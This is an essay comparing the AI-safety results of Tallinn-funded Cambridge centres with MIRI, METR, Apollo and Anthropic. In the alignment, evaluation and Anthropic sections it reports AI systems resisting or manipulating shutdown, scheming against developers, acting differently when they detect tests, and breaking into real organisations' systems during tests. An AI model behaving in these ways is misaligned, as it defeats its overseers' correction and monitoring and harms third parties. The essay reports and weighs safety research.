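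Sempere was much more positive about the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which had 75 parliamentarians and spent roughly $40,000 on one full-time employee in 2020. He thought it was building useful influence, though by its own account it had not yet changed government policy. His one reservation about its advisers was that the group was so close to CSER, and he would have preferred more of them to come from FHI. But counting researchers left out CSER's role in helping to start the group, which he would have liked to see grow.

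Larks's agreement with Sempere later that year added only a little evidence. Larks had formed a similar impression from reading CSER's papers for several years, but had also read Sempere's evaluation, and both applied the priorities of the same movement. Their factual claim is still credible because it fits the sample of CSER's papers from 2019.

A new donor needs to know what extra money would do, which neither reviewer's average measures. Suppose a centre has 23 researchers, five of whom work on AI safety. If a donor's gift pays for a sixth AI safety researcher, all of it goes to AI safety, even though most of the centre's existing budget does not. If the gift goes into the general budget and the centre spends it in the same proportions as before, only about a fifth of it goes to AI safety. A low average is therefore a good reason to restrict a gift to particular work, but not necessarily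 a reason to give nothing.

### Grants after the first years

Some later funders supported particular people or projects. The Long-Term Future Fund, through which effective altruists pool donations, awarded Avin $40,000 in April 2019 for his role-playing exercises on AI strategy and for helping new researchers into the field. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded a CFI project on benchmarks for AI agents. These grants suggest confidence in Avin's and José Hernández-Orallo's research, but are not judgements on either centre as a whole.

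| Funder | Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | CSER | By 2020 | Help in kind | Services that are hard to arrange inside a university |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Shahar Avin | April 2019 | $40,000 | Role-play for AI strategy, and training |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | CSER | By June 2022 | Over $200,000 | SFF does not usually explain individual grants |
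| Future of Life Institute | CSER | By July 2023 | $1,000,000 | General support, including the director's post |

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) helps university groups with tasks such as hiring engineers and assistants, which can be slow under university rules. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, BERI launched in 2017 and Tallinn funded its grants programme. BERI's help may not appear in CSER's accounts, so a list of cash grants may understate what Tallinn gave the centre after his seed gift. Larks thought BERI's approach was a promising way to help university researchers, and noted in 2020 that donors could earmark gifts for its work with CSER, FHI and Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre.

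SFF's method makes its grants harder to interpret than an ordinary committee's. Several recommenders read the applications, and each estimates how much good further money would do at each organisation. The funder, often Tallinn, decides how much influence each recommender has. A simulation then distributes the money in small amounts, with each recommender's share going wherever that person thinks it would do the most good at that point. The process is designed to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about.

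In a hypothetical case, three recommenders each direct $100,000. All three score a rival at 5, but the first scores CSER at 10 and the other two score it at 2. CSER's average score is 4.7, below the rival's, but it still receives $100,000 from the first recommender. A grant from SFF may therefore mean that one well-informed person thought highly of CSER and most of the others did not.

### What repeat grants can and cannot show

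A repeat funder has usually seen the results of its first grant, so a second grant is some evidence that it was satisfied. But it may also give again because it knows the staff or wants to keep open an organisation it helped create. Tallinn, who co-founded CSER, had such a reason to support it. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Matt Wage, one of CSER's early donors, was among the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund when it made its grant to Avin. Several grants from such closely connected people are weaker evidence than the same number from strangers would be.

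The size of a grant is also a poor guide to a funder's opinion. SFF's $200,000 was about 15% of what CSER spent in 2021, but SFF may have thought that other groups needed the money more. CSER told Larks that its existing grants would end at various dates up to mid-2024, so it already had money for much of its work. University overheads can also discourage funders, since part of a donation may go on buildings and administration. In 2021 Oxford had temporarily banned FHI from raising funds, so a donor who gave it nothing that year might still have admired its research.

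The Future of Life Institute at least explained why it paid for the director's post. For SFF, the most useful evidence would be the recommenders' notes and the amount CSER requested. A $200,000 grant would be a stronger endorsement if CSER had asked for $200,000 than if it had asked for $1 million.

The Templeton World Charity Foundation is the most independent of CSER's repeat funders, because it belongs to neither Tallinn's circle nor the effective altruism movement. Its second grant, though only 59% as large as the first, suggests that it was reasonably satisfied with the first project. Neither project was mainly about AI, so the Foundation could have been pleased with CSER for reasons other than its AI work.

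## Comparison with Tallinn's alignment-focused grants and investments

Jaan Tallinn has also backed groups that work more directly on alignment, which have produced more alignment research than the Cambridge centres. The centres do better on evaluation methods and governance, though how cheaply they did so depends on how much of CFI's grant counts as AI safety spending. Tallinn's investment in the AI company Anthropic probably matters more than all of these grants together, and people in the field disagree about whether it has done good or harm.

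### Who could have chosen differently

The comparison makes sense for Tallinn and other donors whose main aim is to reduce the risks of AI, but not for the Leverhulme Trust, which funds research of every kind. The Trust has made no publicly known award for alignment alone. The closest is the Berkeley project on value alignment within CFI.

Tallinn had more choice, and much more money than his gift to CSER suggests. Tallinn (2025) reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024, excluding $2 million for administration and software. He had promised to give at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, which came to $42 million. The $200,000 that started CSER was about 0.4% of what he gave in 2024.

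Much of Tallinn's money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which allocated about $34 million in 2025, including about $29 million for work on AI. Tallinn's priorities guide the people who recommend the grants, but SFF says they can, and sometimes do, support applications outside those priorities. SFF also funds work other than alignment. It has supported CSER, and its 2026 list includes ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe.

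### The comparators and their money

Four recipients cover the main kinds of alignment-focused work Tallinn has funded. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on the theory of alignment. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI systems can do without human help, and Apollo Research tests whether they deceive the people in charge of them. Anthropic develops the Claude models and does a large amount of safety research.

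| Recipient | Kind of support | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSER | Seed gift | From 2012 | About $200,000 |
| MIRI | SFF matching grant | 2025 | Up to $1.6 million |
| METR | SFF grant, partly matching | 2025 | $548,000 |
| Apollo Research | SFF grant from two donors | 2026 | $315,000 |
| Anthropic | Investment round led by Tallinn | May 2021 | $124 million from all investors |

MIRI announced its matching grant at the start of its December 2025 fundraising campaign, and would receive the full amount only if other donors gave as much. METR's figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, which divides it into $120,000 and another $428,000 that includes matching money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) warned that some of that year's recommendations might never become grants.

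Tallinn can easily get too much credit for grants made through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The fund lists the sources of Apollo's grant as Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the amounts as "$9,000 and $306,000". If the amounts follow the order of the names, Tallinn gave less than 3% of the money. He is a minor funder of METR too. In 2024, the Audacious Project, a group of donors, promised METR about $17 million, roughly 31 times METR's SFF grant. METR's achievements are therefore a fair measure of what evaluation research can produce, but they don't show how much Tallinn's money contributed.

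Anthropic should be counted separately from Tallinn's grants because he bought shares in it. Unlike a grant, an investment can return money that the investor then gives away. If an investor puts $10 million into a company, sells the shares for $500 million and donates half of the proceeds, the investment has funded $250 million of donations. If the company fails, the investor loses the $10 million, as with a grant. Tallinn's share of the $124 million and his return are not public. A large profit would also be poor evidence that the investment made AI safer, since a company can make its investors rich by building AI faster than its rivals.

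### Alignment research

MIRI's most lasting contribution is a set of problems and concepts. One of them is corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people. In a 2015 paper, three MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) asked how to give a machine a shutdown button that it would not resist. Their reasoning can be put in numbers:

1. The machine scores 10 for finishing its task and 5 for shutting down when someone presses the button. It then has a reason to stop people from pressing it.
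2. The designers raise the score for shutting down to 15. The machine now has a reason to press the button itself, or to frighten someone into pressing it.
3. The designers make both scores 10. The machine no longer cares whether anyone presses the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into any new machine it designs.

The paper did not solve the problem. The Berkeley off-switch argument, in which the machine is unsure what people want, was a later attempt to solve it.

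*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of the field's donors and organisations by Campos and Schiff, credits MIRI and FHI with a long-lasting influence on AI safety. Researchers still use many of the concepts they promoted, including "agents", "corrigibility" and "alignment". The Cambridge centres have no comparable record in alignment theory. Huw Price's conferences on decision theory dealt with related questions, but MIRI had made decision theory part of alignment research before CFI opened.

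A survey of recent work gives a rough idea of what has happened since. Arb Research, a small research consultancy, publishes an annual review of technical AI safety. The latest covers the year to the end of November 2025 and has about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before. Its team drew up a list of research agendas, described the aim of each, and collected papers and posts that belonged to it. These are some of the totals:

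| Entry in the review | Listed outputs | Connection with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21 | Tallinn's investment |
| Corrigibility, two entries | 19 | A problem MIRI helped to define |
| Measuring how much AI can do alone | 13 | METR's main work |
| Foundations of agency | 10 | A field MIRI helped to start |
| Tests for scheming | 7 | Apollo's main work |
| Machines that learn what people want | 5 | The approach of CFI's Berkeley spoke |

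CSER and CFI do not appear in the descriptions of these agendas. But the review opens with a chart of how 18 abilities changed between GPT-3 and o1, and the chart's data come from the general scales for language models that CFI researchers helped create.

Arb Research deliberately left out policy, strategy, misuse and general tests of ability, which make up most of the two centres' work, so its review does not show that Cambridge has done almost nothing for AI safety. The team also spent only about two hours on each entry and warned that leaving out a paper or researcher was not strong evidence against its relevance. The review is still a reasonable guide to alignment, where the Cambridge centres have produced little beyond CFI's share in the Berkeley research.

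### Evaluation methods

CFI compares much better on ways of measuring AI. In a companion essay to the review, *AI in 2025* (2025), Gavin Leech of Arb Research argued that most benchmarks are poor guides even to which model is stronger. The three measures he distrusted least were the CFI-linked scales, METR's tests of software tasks, and an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. He liked the scales best because they show which abilities a test requires and predict results on unfamiliar questions. He was not wholly independent, since Lexin Zhou, the lead author of the scales, and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI had run many of the essay's tests for him without pay.

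METR's measure is simpler, and a minister can understand it without knowing any statistics. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026.

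The CFI-linked scales give more detail. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depends mostly on its size, while step-by-step reasoning improves its logic and its ability to model other minds. Modeling other minds matters to safety researchers because a system needs this ability to deceive someone well. The scales can also reveal a loss that a single score would not show. According to Leech, OpenAI's o3 scored lower than its predecessor on two of the 18 abilities (11%), despite being stronger overall.

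In Leech's essay, METR's measure showed exponential growth, while the scales showed rapid growth that slowed after o1, possibly to a linear rate. The two methods measure different things, so both results may be right. Both also lack enough hard material to test the newest systems. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and Zhou and colleagues had too few difficult questions for o1.

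Apollo studies what models tend to do, which the scales do not measure. In a 2024 study, its researchers gave six models a goal and put them in situations where deceiving their developers would help achieve it. Five of the six schemed in at least one test. The following year, Apollo and OpenAI trained o3 to reason about rules against secret misbehaviour. The share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%, although part of the drop may be due to the model getting better at recognising tests.

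Critics call such tests contrived. They argue that a model may be acting out a familiar story about an evil machine, and that researchers are reading human motives into its behaviour. Leech described one study with more natural prompts in which models attempted manipulation at most 4% of the time. But small changes to a model's set-up had large effects, and removing its tools could raise the rate of scheming to 30%. The artificial tests do show that models can scheme, though they may exaggerate how often this happens in ordinary use.

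CFI's methods compare well scientifically with METR's and Apollo's. METR and Apollo have been more useful in practice because AI companies have given both access to new models, and a good test helps most when someone runs it on a powerful system before release.

### Governance and people

The Cambridge centres worked on a wider range of governance questions than any of the four comparators. Their researchers helped write the reports on misuse, checking developers' claims and control of computing power, and they advised governments directly. METR, however, set out a specific measure that companies adopted. In September 2023, while still part of the Alignment Research Center in California, it described the responsible scaling policy, in which a company says in advance which dangerous abilities would oblige it to add safeguards or stop. Anthropic published the first such policy that month, with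 METR's advice. The other five companies in CFI's review had no equivalent at the time, but promised one at the Seoul summit.

METR therefore seems to have contributed more to creating the policies, while CFI helped the public see which companies lacked one. Neither could make the policies last, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors.

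Tallinn's network also tries to influence governance directly. Survival and Flourishing Corp, a sister organisation of SFF, offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million to whoever starts a system in which leading AI companies inspect one another's security before releasing a model. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield helped to lead a 2020 report that similarly aimed to let competitors check each other's claims. The prize adds a financial incentive, but no company has won it yet.

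There is too little evidence to say whether Cambridge or the alignment-focused organisations Tallinn funded did better at training researchers. MIRI can claim some credit for the career of Evan Hubinger, who worked there on how a trained system might come to pursue goals its designers never intended and now leads safety research at Anthropic, as Cambridge can for Avin's and Jess Whittlestone's. Both claims are uncertain because the institutions selected people who might have succeeded anyway. Nobody has tracked everyone who passed through MIRI, METR or Apollo, so their effect on alumni is even harder to assess than CSER's.

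| Area | Cambridge centres | Comparators | Stronger record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Part of the Berkeley research; decision theory | MIRI's concepts; Anthropic's experiments | Comparators, clearly |
| Evaluation methods | General scales; animal tests | Time horizons; scheming tests | About equal in method, comparators in use |
| Governance | Many reports; advice to governments | Scaling policies | Cambridge in range, METR in adoption |
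| People trained | A few known moves into policy and government | A few known moves into AI companies | Unknown |

### How much CFI's safety work cost

These results also have to be weighed against their cost. Only part of the £10 million Leverhulme grant counts, because CFI also worked on other subjects. Nobody has published the share that went to AI safety, but 10% would be £1 million and 30% would be £3 million.

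A simple score shows how much this matters. Suppose CFI produced three useful technical results and six useful governance results. An evaluation group spent £2 million and produced eight technical results and two on governance. A donor can give each governance result a weight *w*, where 1 means that it is worth as much as a technical result:

*value per £1 million = (technical results + w × governance results) ÷ cost in £ millions*

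| Value placed on governance | CFI, 10% share | CFI, 30% share | Evaluation group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*w* = 0) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Half (*w* = 0.5) | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Equal (*w* = 1) | 9.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The results are invented, but they show how the ranking depends on CFI's share and the value a donor places on governance work. A donor who cares only about technical work should prefer the evaluation group at either share. If CFI's share is 10%, it moves ahead once a governance result is worth more than a fifth of a technical one, but if its share is 30%, a governance result must be worth more than three technical ones. If the donor values governance and technical results equally, CFI and the evaluation group are level when CFI's share is 18%.

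This calculation makes CFI look better the less it spent on AI safety, so its supporters might be tempted to define AI safety narrowly when they add up the costs and broadly when they count the results. Someone who counts a study of hiring software among the results should also count the salaries of the people who did it. Staff time is the best basis for working out the share of CFI's spending that went to AI safety, and CFI could estimate it from its own records.

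These figures suit a donor who can restrict a gift to AI safety work. A donor who can't should use the full £10 million, unless they also value CFI's other research. Using the full amount, CFI would score only 0.9 in the example, even with governance work counted at full value. Tallinn paid none of these sums, because the Trust provided the grant, so the value he got for his own money depends on how much other funding his seed gift helped attract.

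### Failures and harms among the grants

MIRI, which Tallinn supported to solve alignment, began a new research programme in 2017 and kept most of it private. At the end of 2020 it reported that the work had made little progress and that its leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, considered it largely a failure. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It had concluded that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time and that the only realistic hope was for governments to halt the most advanced AI development.

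MIRI's defenders can reply that a donor should expect most attempts at a very hard problem to fail. The early papers gave other researchers a clearer idea of its difficulties, and an admission of failure saves them from repeating the work. This defends the original funding well, but it is less convincing for the private programme, because other researchers could learn little from unpublished results. Campos and Schiff also reported a criticism that only a minority of people at MIRI and FHI had a background in technical AI research, so their ideas might not apply to real systems.

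MIRI warned AI companies about the dangers of AI, but it may also have helped to speed up AI's development. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to hasten artificial general intelligence, and it turned to the dangers only in 2005. According to Campos and Schiff, he later introduced two of DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who was MIRI's lead donor and became DeepMind's first investor. The founders might well have met Thiel or another investor without his help.

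This worry led Lightcone Infrastructure, a Californian organisation that SFF has supported, to close one of its main programmes. Its leaders seriously doubted whether the programme had done more good than harm, and feared that it had given people opportunities to speed up AI. The Cambridge centres have faced this criticism less often, partly because they train no large models and have introduced few founders to investors. Their evaluation research could also help developers, but its effect would be much smaller than that of a new AI company.

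### Did funding Anthropic make AI safer?

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that people worried about AI should work on the most advanced systems, because that was the only way to study the real dangers and show that AI could be developed more safely. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round and also took part in the second, in 2022.

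The case against these investments is that Anthropic added another strong competitor. Each new Claude model put pressure on OpenAI and Google to release something better, and the competition attracted investors and engineers to the whole industry. According to Campos and Schiff, some people consider companies like Anthropic much more careful than rivals such as Meta, while others mainly blame companies like Anthropic for accelerating AI development and doubt that their safety research makes up for it.

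Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that funding one also spread the technology. In March that year, he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The pause would have applied to the company he had invested in.

Anthropic's safety research is the best reply to the critics. Arb Research's review lists more outputs from Anthropic than from OpenAI (13) or Google DeepMind (14). Some of that research has also exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's own models. *AI in 2025* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised in 58% of cases that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed this recognition by altering the model's internal activity, its rate of misbehaviour in tests designed to elicit it rose from zero to between 1% and 9%. Outsiders could not easily have done that experiment, because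 it requires access to a leading model's internals.

The research continued in January 2026 with *The Assistant Axis*, by Christina Lu and colleagues in and around Anthropic's fellowship programme. The paper described a pattern of internal activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to its role as a helpful assistant. Long emotional conversations and some attempts at manipulation pushed models away from that role. When the researchers kept the activity within its normal range, harmful answers became much less common. The study used openly available models, so it did not depend on access to Claude.

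Anthropic's record in 2026 also includes serious failures. In July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks, and in September it disclosed a fourth incident. Defenders can point out that Anthropic reported these failures itself and stopped to fix them, though critics can answer that none would have happened if Anthropic and other companies had not built such capable models.

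The effect of Tallinn's money is separate from the effect of Anthropic itself, because the company could probably have raised money without him, though perhaps from investors who cared less about safety. Its founders were well known, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, joined the first round. Campos and Schiff recounted a similar argument about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics said the grant had helped OpenAI speed up AI. Defenders replied that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money slightly earlier or from someone else, so the grant made little difference to progress while giving Open Philanthropy some say over safety.

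This reply reduces Tallinn's credit as well as his blame. If there was a 20% chance that Anthropic would not have existed without him, he is responsible for a fifth of the company's expected benefits and harms. His supporters can't give him full credit for Anthropic's alignment research and then excuse the acceleration by saying that somebody else would have funded the company.

### One success and the whole portfolio

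A portfolio of risky bets can depend almost entirely on one result. Suppose a donor makes ten equal grants. Each has a 5% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does 1 unit. The expected value of a grant is:

*(0.05 × 100) + (0.95 × 1) = 5.95 units*

Yet there is a 60% chance that none of the ten will be a great success, in which case they produce only 10 units in total. If exactly one is a great success, they produce 109. Two donors who choose equally well can therefore end up with very different records. A centre with steady, modest results will usually look better than a single grant from such a portfolio, but far worse than a grant that is a great success.

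Harm can dominate in the same way. Suppose nine grants do 1 unit of good each and an investment in an AI company does either 100 units of good or 100 of harm. If the chance of good is 55%, the portfolio's expected value is 19 units. If it is 45%, the expected value is −1. Informed people disagree about that probability, and a ten-point difference in it determines whether the portfolio was worthwhile, so more precise estimates for the nine smaller grants would hardly help.

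Campos and Schiff explained why such disagreements last. People trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened get little feedback, unlike conservationists, who can count animals. They must rely on indirect signs, such as research papers or a company's culture, and their choice of signs depends on what they already believe about AI. A donor who thinks alignment is nearly impossible will see Anthropic's papers as a distraction, while one who thinks it can be solved by experiment will see them as the most useful work in the field.

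### The problem of hindsight

The choice of comparators also favours Tallinn's other bets, since METR, Apollo and Anthropic are well known because they succeeded. None of them existed when he started CSER in 2012 or when the Leverhulme Trust chose CFI in 2015. A donor to AI risk work in 2012 could have chosen MIRI or FHI. Of the comparators here, only MIRI is a fair one for the seed gift, and its record is mixed. It had more influence on alignment research than CSER, but it lost faith in its own programme.

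Hindsight can also distort the comparison in the other direction. By 2026, governments were testing AI models and companies had published safety plans, so early governance research looks wiser than it might have in 2012. If a breakthrough in theory had come first, MIRI's work might look like the obvious choice and the policy reports like a diversion. A fair judgement of the original decision depends on what a donor could have known at the time. Tallinn knew that hardly anyone worked on AI risk and that nobody knew which approach would succeed, which was a good reason to support several.

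The comparison is also uneven because reviewers have gone through CSER's papers one by one and criticised the weak ones, while METR and Apollo usually come up for their best-known findings. Almost any research centre would look poor if its average paper were compared with another group's greatest success. A fairer comparison would match the general scales with METR's time horizons, and a typical CSER paper with a typical SFF grant.

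A researcher could do the second comparison properly, because SFF publishes its grants. They could take every AI grant from one early round, including those to groups that later closed, and ask reviewers to judge what each had produced after five years. The reviewers would also assess CSER's and CFI's work from the same years, without being told who had funded it. Arb Research's "graveyard" of inactive research agendas would help to find failures that donors and recipients have little reason to advertise.
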